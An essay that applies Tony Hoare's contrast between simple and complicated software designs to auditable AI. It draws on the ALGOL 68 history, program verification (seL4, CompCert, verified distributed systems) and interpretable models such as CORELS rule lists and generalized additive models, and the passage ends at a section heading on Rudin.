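# Hoare's two ways of designing software, applied to auditable AI systems

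## Hoare's argument and what it assumes

Tony Hoare (1934–2026) was a British computer scientist who invented the sorting method Quicksort and a system of rules for proving programs correct. He received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, on 27 October 1980, and in his lecture that day he contrasted two ways of designing software. One is to make the design so simple that people can see it has no faults, and the other is to make it so complicated that people cannot see its faults. Programmers usually repeat the remark as advice about style, but it is also a claim about the evidence a person must be able to see before trusting a system that somebody else built.

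Companies and governments now rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose inner workings even their developers understand poorly. Outsiders want to check these systems, and several lines of research try to make this easier by simplifying some part of the system. How far Hoare's reasoning applies to that research depends on what he argued and what he assumed.

### The Elliott 503 Mark II

In *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) traced the lesson to one of his own failures. In the early 1960s he worked for Elliott Brothers, a small London computer manufacturer. His team had delivered a compiler for nearly all of the language ALGOL 60, and customers liked it. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions for the machine. The team's next project, the Mark II software for the company's 503 computer, was bigger. It was to include an assembler, automatic storage management,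 input and output buffering, a filing system on magnetic tape, a fuller ALGOL compiler and a FORTRAN compiler. Fifteen programmers worked on it, and delivery was due in March 1965.

The project missed its March deadline and a revised one in June. Hoare stopped believing the schedules and looked into the project himself. Nobody had planned how the programs would share the machine's main store, its scarcest resource, because each programmer expected the assembler or the storage scheme to handle it. Nor had anyone added up the space needed by the company's own software, which already filled the main store and left customers no room to run anything. The team cut its plans back to the new ALGOL compiler and finished it on time, but it translated only two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the old one. The machine was spending its time moving data to and from a backing store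 fifteen times slower than the main one. Three weeks of repairs raised the speed to eight characters a second. The company then abandoned the whole project, losing over thirty man-years of programming.

Hoare's managers each had a different theory of what had gone wrong. Andrew St. Johnston, a general manager of the parent company, told him, "You let your programmers do things which you yourself do not understand." Hoare at first thought St. Johnston was out of touch, because he believed no one person could understand the whole of such a product. He later decided that St. Johnston was right and let nobody build anything that Hoare himself did not understand. He also sent small teams to ask groups of customers what they wanted and refused any feature that would take more than three months. The teams began to deliver on the promised dates, and by Hoare's account the company recovered within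 a year.

This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show how much of the recovery was due to the rule, because the teams were also smaller, the requests were easier, and Hoare no longer had hardware to look after. The notes from the programmers' own inquest, held on 22 October 1965, list overambition as the main failure, as well as bad estimates and poor coordination. Still, the episode shows what sort of fault Hoare had in mind. A deficiency is a way in which a system fails to do what its users need, whether or not anyone has noticed. A compiler that translates every program correctly still has a deficiency if it processes only two characters a second.

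### The ALGOL 68 dispute

A week after the inquest, Hoare was in Saint-Pierre-de-Chartreuse, France, with the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) working group in charge of ALGOL, which wanted a successor to ALGOL 60. Niklaus Wirth had drafted one at the group's request, with Hoare's help, and Hoare thought it excellent and realistic. Aad van Wijngaarden of Amsterdam had brought a more ambitious design in a short, incomplete and rather incomprehensible document. In Hoare's telling, the group chose van Wijngaarden's design over Wirth's, and nobody heeded his warnings about its obscurity and complexity. From this Hoare concluded in the lecture that a designer can make software either "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies".

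The record in the minutes is less clear-cut. Lindsey, in *A History of ALGOL 68*, reports that the formal resolution committed the group to van Wijngaarden's notation for describing a language, whichever language it finally chose. He finds it unclear whether the group had also accepted van Wijngaarden's ideas about the language itself. The group spent most of the meeting on the Wirth–Hoare proposal and asked four people, including Wirth and Hoare, to prepare a joint draft. The language grew over the next three years, although Hoare tried several times to limit it. Lindsey co-wrote the group's introduction to ALGOL 68 and helped revise the language's definition, so he is hardly neutral, but he too calls van Wijngaarden's first document "exceedingly hard to read".

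The group accepted the report on ALGOL 68 in December 1968. Hoare had helped propose the motion to send it to IFIP, but in the last hour of the same meeting he signed a dissent produced by members unhappy with the covering letter. In *Minority Report*, Dijkstra, Duncan and colleagues (1970) judged the experiment "a failure in both respects", as a way of describing a language and as a language. Their argument about the description is close to Hoare's later remark. They considered the description's size and inaccessibility a warning in themselves, and found it "only to be expected" that closer scrutiny had turned up grave deficiencies. An IFIP committee refused to forward the dissent, which Hoare called suppression, but the *ALGOL Bulletin* printed it.

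The dissenters' position was not obviously the simpler one. At a colloquium in Zürich in 1968, van Wijngaarden's team defended their draft for its "clarity, simplicity, generality, and conciseness". They wanted what they called orthogonality, a small number of concepts that combine freely, without special cases. For example, van Wijngaarden let a reference, which is a value that points to another value, point to anything, which made the rules more uniform. Hoare wanted references to point only to records, a kind of structured data, which adds a restriction to the rules but leaves the reader of a program with fewer possibilities to consider. Both men could call their choice the simple one, so anyone who claims that a design is simple needs to specify for whom and for what task.

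Lindsey also reports that ALGOL 68 was very safe to use, and that sizeable programs often worked the first time once they compiled. He blames its poor uptake on a few trouble spots that made it too hard to implement, in parts of the language so obscure that only implementers noticed them. This gives some support to Hoare's argument, because a committee of experts had approved a design with defects that came to light when people tried to implement it.

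Hoare gave two more examples, PL/I and Ada. PL/I was meant to serve every computer application, and its designers made about seven thousand corrections to it before they proposed it as a standard in 1968. He thought Ada, which the United States Department of Defense was then sponsoring, had given up its early aims of reliability and simplicity for power. He asked his audience to keep Ada, as it then stood, out of nuclear power stations and missile systems.

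### The wordplay and its sequel

Hoare's descriptions of the two designs use nearly the same words but apply "obvious" to different things. In the first design, the absence of deficiencies is obvious, because a reader can take in the whole design and see that it has none. In the second, no deficiency is obvious, which depends on what the reader can notice as well as on the design. Let D(x) mean "x is a deficiency" and O mean "a reader can plainly see that". The first design satisfies O(¬∃x D(x)). The second satisfies only ¬∃x O(D(x)), which is true of a design with no deficiencies and also of one with a thousand hidden ones.

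A review that finds nothing is better evidence that a design is sound when the design is simple, because the reviewer is more likely to catch a serious fault if there is one. Suppose a design is as likely as not to contain such a fault, and a reviewer finds none. If the reviewer would have caught it 95 times in 100, the odds that it is there fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 20. If the reviewer would have caught it only 10 times in 100, they fall only to 9 to 10. A simple design can still be wrong, but somebody can see the fault and fix it. A complicated design may be free of faults without anyone being able to tell.

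Hoare immediately added that the first way is far more difficult. He said it takes the same skill and even inspiration as discovering the simple physical laws behind complex phenomena. It also requires a designer to accept objectives "limited by physical, logical, and technological constraints" and to compromise when objectives conflict. Quotations often omit this part. After Hoare's death in March 2026, Spicer (2026), in *In Memoriam* on the Computer History Museum's site, and Kellogg College's *Remembering Honorary Fellow Sir Charles Antony Richard Hoare* both gave the contrast without it. The shortened remark sounds as though designers choose complexity out of carelessness, whereas the full passage explains that simplicity is difficult to achieve and requires doing less. Later in the lecture, Hoare said that "the price of reliability is the pursuit of the utmost simplicity", though Hoare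 (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, credited reliability to inspection, testing and the steady removal of errors.

Hoare's lecture is about programming languages and software and does not mention AI. He objected to elaborate structure, in which features interact in ways nobody has worked out and definitions are too long to hold in mind. Dividing a system into many modules does not address this objection if people still cannot see how the modules work together. Hoare listed six parts of the Mark II, several of which existed to serve the others. Each programmer relied on some other part to manage the store, and nobody checked whether it did.

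### Written programs and learned models

Suppose a bank wants to hold suspicious payments. A programmer could write a rule that holds any payment above £10,000 to an account the customer has never paid before. Anyone at the bank can read the rule, question it and predict what it will do. The bank could instead collect a million past payments, mark the fraudulent ones, and train a model on them. Models built by deep learning, the method behind most current AI, learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts. Such a model consists of layers of small, connected processing units called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

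A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set in training, called weights, and only a little on rules that a person wrote. People still write the training program and the code that runs the finished model, but reading that code does not show which payments the bank will hold, because that depends on the weights. The model is usually one part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A designer who wants simplicity can therefore look for it inside the model or in the parts around it.

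A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough to judge the system's behaviour against it. A sorting program's specification might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Specifications need not be short. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) offers a maxim adapted from the computer scientist Alan Kay: "simple things should have simple specifications, and complex things should have specifications." Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

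A module is a part of a system that people can understand and check through its interface (what goes in and what comes out) without knowing how the rest of the system works. Having its own file or team is not enough to make a part a module. An interpretable model is one whose actual decision procedure a person can read and follow, as with the bank's £10,000 rule. An opaque component is a part whose workings people cannot follow well enough to predict its behaviour, even with full access to it. Opacity is therefore different from secrecy, and a model can remain just as opaque after a company publishes all its weights.

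In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets some standard. This is roughly the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for outside auditors to get deep access to AI companies' non-public information. The paper uses "verification" more loosely than computer scientists do, to mean confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used for training. An auditor can confirm such a figure without proving anything about what the model will do. An auditable architecture is an arrangement of parts that lets an outsider check stated claims about the whole system.

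### Five assumptions

Hoare's argument works for written programs because several conditions hold, most of which he didn't need to state. Each has some basis in the lecture but may not hold for a given AI design.

1. Someone can say what a deficiency is. To see that a design has no deficiencies, a reader must know what would count as one. The 1965 inquest called an unclear specification "one of the surest signs of a deficiency in the program it describes", and concluded that the same person should design the program and its specification together. A sorting program meets this condition easily. A chatbot that should give good advice to anyone on any subject does not, as nobody has an equally exact statement of what good advice is.

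2. Designers choose the design. Hoare's rule at Elliott could work because every feature had to get past a person with the power to refuse it. He told the ALGOL story in the same terms: a designer can always add an omitted feature later, but can never remove one that went in before people understood it. Developers of learned models make no such list of features, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the current understanding of these models to that of growing brains rather than aeroplanes.

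3. What people read is what runs. The first principle of Hoare's early ALGOL compiler was that programmers should be able to predict and understand every result, or error message, from the text of their own program. That makes the compiler a trusted part, one that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, and Hoare said as much: without absolute confidence in it, nobody could have confidence in the results of any program. People who study a learned model often read something else, such as a simplified description of it, and the description may not match the computation.

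4. People can check the parts separately. Hoare quoted a talk that Alan Turing gave in 1950 on checking a large program. Someone who has only a column of figures and the final sum must check the whole addition at one sitting. If the adder has also written down the total and the carry for each column, the checker can take the columns one at a time. PL/I was Hoare's example of the opposite, a language in which the correctness of each part of a program depended on every other part having avoided the language's traps.

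5. The reader will notice the faults. "Obviously" needs somebody to whom the thing is obvious, and the lecture gives reasons for doubt. The ALGOL experts had the drafts in front of them and, Hoare complained, "could not see the defects of the design". His own record was not perfect either. In October 1963 he passed on to the group a request from his customers, to drop the rule that programmers must declare every variable before using it. The proposal was short and easy to understand. The others turned it down, because compulsory declarations let a compiler catch mistakes that are very expensive to find in a running program. Hoare had thought the suggestion innocent, and they had to persuade him that it was not.

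## How simplicity makes ordinary software checkable

Nobody can run a program on every possible input, and few people can hold a large program in mind. A simple design lets a reader split the question of whether the program is right into small questions and settle them one at a time. Alan Turing described this method in a Cambridge talk, *Checking a large routine* (1949). (Hoare's lecture dates the talk to 1950, but the archive of Turing's papers dates it to 24 June 1949.) Turing proposed that a program's writer should also write down several "definite assertions" about it, which another person can check one by one and which together make it easy to see that the whole program is right. The column totals and carries in a long addition are such assertions. Turing's worked example was a routine for computing factorials.

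### Assertions and invariants

Hoare, who did not know of Turing's talk, got the same idea from a preprint by Robert Floyd that he found in October 1968. A year later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gave the idea a notation and a short set of rules. Textbooks usually write the notation, now called the Hoare triple, as {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of program, and P and Q are statements about the values of its variables. The triple means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is a true triple, where ":=" means "becomes".

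One rule joins pieces of a program. If {P} C {R} and {R} D {Q} are both true, then so is {P} C; D {Q}, where the semicolon means "followed by". A reader can check C without looking at D, because D depends on C only for R.

Loops have their own rule. If a statement I is true before the loop starts, and each pass leaves it true, then I is still true when the loop ends, however many passes there were. Programmers call I the loop's invariant. In symbols, if {I ∧ B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}, where B is the condition for another pass and S is the body of the loop.

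The factorial of n, or n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1. This program computes it for any whole number n that is not negative:

```
r := 0;  u := 1;
while r < n do
    r := r + 1;
    u := u × r
```

The invariant is that u = r! and r ≤ n. At the start, r is 0 and u is 1, so the invariant is true, because 0! = 1 and n is at least 0. Suppose the invariant is true before a step and r is some k less than n, so u = k!. The first line of the body makes r equal to k + 1, which is still no more than n. The second makes u equal to k! × (k + 1), which is (k + 1)!, so u = r! again. The loop stops when r is no longer less than n. The invariant rules out r being more than n, so r = n and u = n!.

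A test with n = 4 would show u taking the values 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24, and would confirm the program only for that input. The argument above covers every n, and it is the same length for n = 4,000 as for n = 4. The amount of checking depends on the length of the program's text and the number of assertions, not on how many steps the machine takes.

A triple does not show that the program finishes. That needs a separate argument. Here, n − r is a whole number that falls by one at each pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop must end. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, uses this quantity and essentially this invariant in a modern version of Turing's routine. Turing's routine had no multiplication operation available, so it uses an inner loop to multiply by repeated addition. The argument about the outer loop hardly changes, because it depends only on the inner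 loop producing the right product. As Hoare pointed out in 1969, a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that meets the same criterion.

The saving is large when the description of what a part does is much shorter than the part itself. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2021) gives the example of a file. To the programs that use it, a file is a sequence of bytes they can read, write, lengthen or shorten. The code behind it handles data blocks, index blocks, caches, storage allocation and crash recovery, none of which the file's user needs to know about.

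The factorial proof has a weak point because it treats u as an ordinary whole number. If the machine stores u in 32 bits, u cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, but 13! is 6,227,020,800. Hoare noted that a machine might then stop, stay at the largest value, or wrap round to zero and carry on, and he warned that a proof based on one of these behaviours holds only on machines that behave that way. The program can therefore be proved correct and still have a deficiency for anyone who needs 13! on a 32-bit machine.

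### Shared variables and side effects

Suppose somebody adds a line to the loop that calls a routine to display its progress, and that routine stores a temporary value in u. The two original lines still look right, but the answer is wrong, and the cause is in code that a reader of the loop had no reason to open. The check of one step relied on an unstated assumption that nothing else changes r or u. To verify that assumption, the reader has to look through every routine that the loop calls, directly or indirectly, and any other code that can interrupt the loop.

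Hoare's 1969 rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, meaning that it doesn't change any variables. In a language that permits side effects, someone has to prove in each case that there are none before using the rules.

The work of checking a program grows quickly when its routines share data. Suppose a program has 100 routines and 50 assertions about its data. If only one routine can access the data that each assertion describes, there are 50 checks to make. If every routine can access all the data, there are 5,000, and each new routine adds another 50. In his 1996 paper, Hoare observed that a line of a proof depends on at most two earlier lines, which are cited explicitly, whereas a line of code depends in principle on every other line in the system. A short program whose routines share all their data can therefore be harder to check than a long one whose parts have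 private variables.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines.

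The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind. They moved device drivers out of it into ordinary programs, and let interrupts take effect only at a few chosen points. They avoided several features of C that make code harder to reason about, such as jumps and pointers to local variables. They wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language in which side effects are explicit, and then rewrote it by hand in C. They proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows, whatever the programs running on top of it try to do. They wrote the proof themselves and used a program, Isabelle/HOL, to check every step.

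The seL4 proof runs to about 200,000 lines, or 27 for every line of C it covers. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on work specific to seL4 and 9 on methods and tools. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would take 8 person-years including its proof, twice the estimate for building one conventionally without a proof. Simplicity did not make seL4 slow. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code, although the team had not yet added the fast message-sending code to the verified code. In an attempt at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1970s, simplifications made for the proof had slowed the kernel by a factor of ten.

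Student projects and a move to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification exposed 144 more. None was deep, and most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that somebody had forgotten to update after a change, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The programmers missed these faults even though the program was small and deliberately plain and they were working from a precise description. This counts against the idea that a simple design makes faults obvious to anyone who reads it. The simplicity of seL4 helped by making a proof feasible, and attempting the proof exposed the faults.

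Later changes to the kernel show that updating a proof takes less work when the software's parts are kept separate. When the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, they altered about 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37%, and updating the proof took about 32% of the effort already spent on it. A later change introduced single-use permissions to reply to a message, which the kernel creates and deletes as it runs. This affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% of the original proof effort, about one person-year, because the kernel had previously restricted tightly when it could create or delete a permission, and assertions throughout the proof relied on those restrictions. The proof for a new call that simply ran a few existing ones in sequence took less than a week. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that the proof had kept up with changes to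 the kernel for almost a decade.

No member of the team could keep the whole proof in mind, but they don't have to, because Isabelle can export a proof in a form that a small, simple program can check independently. The same kind of checker works on proofs written by AI systems. People still need to read the specification, because the proof doesn't show that it describes what users want. seL4's specification is 4,900 lines long, compared with 15,000 for the C code in the same notation. The proof also assumes that the hardware, assembly code, boot code and compiler are correct.

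### Bugs in ordinary and verified compilers

Relying on a compiler is risky. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differ and the original program has only one correct output, at least one compiler is wrong. C does not fully specify the effect of many constructions, so most of the difficulty was in generating programs whose output did not depend on them.

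Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used free compilers. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to delay a release.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the developers' formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. These did less harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty instructions. Csmith found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler, which rearranges code to make it faster, but found none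 in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation.

The bug totals for different compilers are not a fair comparison, because Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly. Csmith's programs also had no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the clean result does not extend to those features. The comparison between the proved and unproved parts of CompCert is more convincing, because all the bugs that produced wrong code lay outside the proof or in its assumptions.

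An optimising compiler is too complex for anyone to tell at a glance that its rearrangements are safe. With a proof that they are, a reader does not need to check the rearrangements and can concentrate on the definitions of the two languages and of what a translation between them must preserve. Those definitions are complex too, as the missing PowerPC limit shows.

### Where verified systems still fail

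Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, following a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages go astray or machines fail. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in them. They found none. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

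| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer of code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The specification | 2 | An assertion in Chapar repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could, in some circumstances, pass an incorrect program |

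These connecting parts usually amounted to a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the systems relied on. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in this layer. The researchers built tests aimed at such places, and the tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

One of Verdi's crashes came from code that the proof did cover. When one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another would run out of memory for nested calls while working out what the first had missed, and stop. The code followed the protocol correctly, but the proof did not account for memory. Hoare's team at Elliott had made a similar mistake in 1965, when nobody added up the space that the Mark II software needed.

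The other specification bug is open to dispute. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised repeated requests and could carry out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap, and that their definition of correctness did not include a guarantee against carrying out a request twice. The researchers counted it as a bug because most programs that use such a system expect that guarantee. Either way, a user who knew only that IronFleet was "verified" could have been wrong about what the proof covered.

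Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in the operating systems and other software underneath. Still, their results agree with those for CompCert. Proof removed the errors that were hardest to find by other means, and most of the remaining errors were where people had made unchecked assumptions about the surroundings.

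### Hoare's reassessment in 1996

Very little software has ever been proved correct, yet most of it works, and Hoare examined why in his 1996 paper. He quoted rough estimates that professionally written programs reached customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines. Telephone exchanges nevertheless ran continuously on tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year, although experts had expected such error rates to severely limit the size of software. One analysis linked several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but attributed only about ten of them to software errors. Hoare concluded that the problem of program correctness had "turned out to be far less serious than predicted".

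Much of Hoare's explanation was about management. Designers had to defend their decisions to experienced colleagues before a project could move to its next stage. Testing helped mainly by checking the people and methods that produced the code, because repeated failures meant something was wrong with how a team worked. Once a program was in use, its developers fixed the errors customers ran into.

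Fixing software while it is in use works well because people use even very general programs in much the same ways, so the errors that matter tend to appear early. The rest can remain almost indefinitely. Hoare imagined a mature system in which customers report a hundred new errors a year, each so rare that it would not recur for five thousand years. The system would contain about half a million errors. Fixing every reported error would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20%, so it is better to leave them alone. Users are content with this system, which is close to the second of the two designs in his 1980 lecture, the one with no obvious deficiencies.

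Hoare also credited over-engineering, the software equivalent of making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be. Programmers add checks for situations that should never arise. Some systems run small programs that search their tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values, which in one kind of system lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. These additions make software bigger, and Hoare warned that the extra bulk might eventually cause the problems it was meant to prevent. But his examples of over-engineering also include bans on pointers, jumps, shared data and global variables, which became practical as computers got faster and cheaper. These bans simplify software by removing the hidden connections that make it impossible to check parts separately.

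Proof played only a small direct part in this, but Hoare thought that research on proof had influenced how people write programs. Programmers adopted much of what makes a program provable, though they did not go on to write the proofs. Programming without jumps became standard practice, and a straightforward proof is always possible for a program without jumps. Local variables, which the rest of a program cannot see or change, come from formal logic.

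The 1996 paper is hard to reconcile with Hoare's 1980 claim that reliability requires the utmost simplicity, since the telephone exchanges were reliable and far from simple. It weakens the argument about evidence much less, because nobody could have seen from the design of those exchanges that they would be reliable. Their operators found out by running and repairing them for years, which is possible only if the failures along the way are tolerable. Hoare noted that a telephone exchange can tolerate losing a little data when it resets a table, but an air traffic control system cannot. He also noted that the error rate often rises sharply again when a new version arrives.

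John Regehr (2012), one of the developers of Csmith, reconsidered Hoare's explanation sixteen years later. He was surprised that Hoare had said so little about modularity, which Regehr would have listed first. He thought the total size of a well-divided system hardly matters to most of its developers, whereas a small system with poor divisions can become unmanageable. He also thought that security had become software's great weakness. That undermines the case for leaving rare errors alone, because an attacker can search for an input that no ordinary user would supply and then use it repeatedly. Regehr knew of no better remedy than proving security properties, though he called proofs about real software "almost unbelievably difficult" to produce and saw no sign of their becoming mainstream. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveyed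 systems that had such proofs, at a time when the practicality of the proofs was still in dispute. Hoare's 1980 argument therefore applies best to the trusted parts of a system, if they are small enough to prove or test thoroughly and their failure would do too much harm to be an acceptable way of finding errors.

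## Predictive models simple enough to read

The most direct way to apply Hoare's first method to machine learning is to make the model short enough to read. Training still sets the numbers, but the programmer fixes the model's form beforehand, as a few rules, a table of points or a set of curves. A reviewer can then read the same model that runs, which is one of the conditions for Hoare's argument to hold. These interpretable models mostly work on tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each fact about it, such as a person's age or number of past arrests.

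### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The program tries them in order and uses the first one that fits.

A scoring system adds or subtracts a few points for each fact and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have drawn up hundreds of these by hand. Cynthia Rudin gives a machine-made example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It has five items and estimates the chance that someone will be arrested within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or over subtracts one. The risk for a total of s points is 1/(1 + e^(1−s)). If someone is released at 22 after two arrests and no other item applies, the total is 2 points and the estimated risk is 73.1%.

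A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the facts about a case, E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve whose shape comes from training. If the outcome is yes or no, E[y] is the probability q of a yes, and g(q) is usually ln(q/(1 − q)), which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. A reader can plot each curve and see how much a given age, for example, adds to the total, whatever the other facts are. If g has this form and all the curves are straight lines, the model is a logistic regression, a much older method. A scoring system is a logistic regression with few terms and whole-number weights. Some versions also include terms for pairs of facts, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can plot as a coloured map.

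### CORELS and COMPAS

Some American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model that anyone can read would do as well. Their program, CORELS, looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

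With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least one training case in 200 to be included. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and works out the lowest value that any continuation of a partial list could reach. If that value is worse than that of the best complete list so far, it discards the partial list and all its continuations. When no partial lists remain, CORELS has proved that no other list made from the same candidate rules does better on the training data.

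On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 19 with no record meets the first rule, and a woman of 30 with five prior offences meets the third. A man of 30 with two prior offences meets none of the first three, so the prediction for him is no arrest. Anyone working through cases by hand can also find a jump that is hard to defend. The prediction for a woman with three prior offences is no arrest if she is 20 but arrest if she is 21, although one would expect the risk to fall with age.

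The researchers trained CORELS on nine-tenths of the records and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times, testing on a different tenth each time. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest.

| | CORELS rule lists | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Age, sex, number of prior offences | Answers to more than 130 questions |
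| Decision procedure | Three or four rules | Secret |
| Mean accuracy on test records | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Standard deviation across the ten tests | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between tests. Eight other methods also did no better to a statistically significant degree, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. All of them were wrong about a third of the time. The short list was therefore as good as anything available, but this reflects the difficulty of predicting rearrest as much as the quality of the list.

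COMPAS is a poor example of a model too complicated to read. Rudin points out that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. The comparison with COMPAS shows that the courts gained no accuracy by accepting secrecy. To see whether complexity improves accuracy, the relevant comparison is with random forests. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes mistakes likely. If clerks get one answer in a hundred wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

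ProPublica, a news organisation, had accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because it wrongly predicted arrest more often for black people than for white people. The CORELS lists show a similar disparity. Because a reader can see that the lists use only age, sex and prior offences, a likely reason is easy to find. Black people in these records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white people. Being able to read the rules lets people argue about the actual rules, but it doesn't settle whether they are fair, because that depends on what a court ought to require of them.

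### The asthma pattern in pneumonia records

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the pattern when deciding whom to admit would have turned away people in serious danger.

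The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. On one set of records, this led to a large loss of accuracy, with AUC falling from 0.86 to 0.77. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

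Caruana and his co-authors returned to the other set, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a generalized additive model with 46 single terms and 10 pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it), 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the readable model roughly matched the network. The asthma pattern appeared again, visible in the model's asthma term. An expert could remove it by setting that term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

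The plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody had suspected this because the rule-learning method had produced no rule about chest pain.

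Ordinary testing would not have caught this. Asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care, so rating them as low-risk improved the model's score. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients will fare under their usual treatment. It is dangerous only when used to decide treatment. Whether the asthma term is a deficiency therefore depends on what the model is for, and spotting it took a reader who knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse.

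### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

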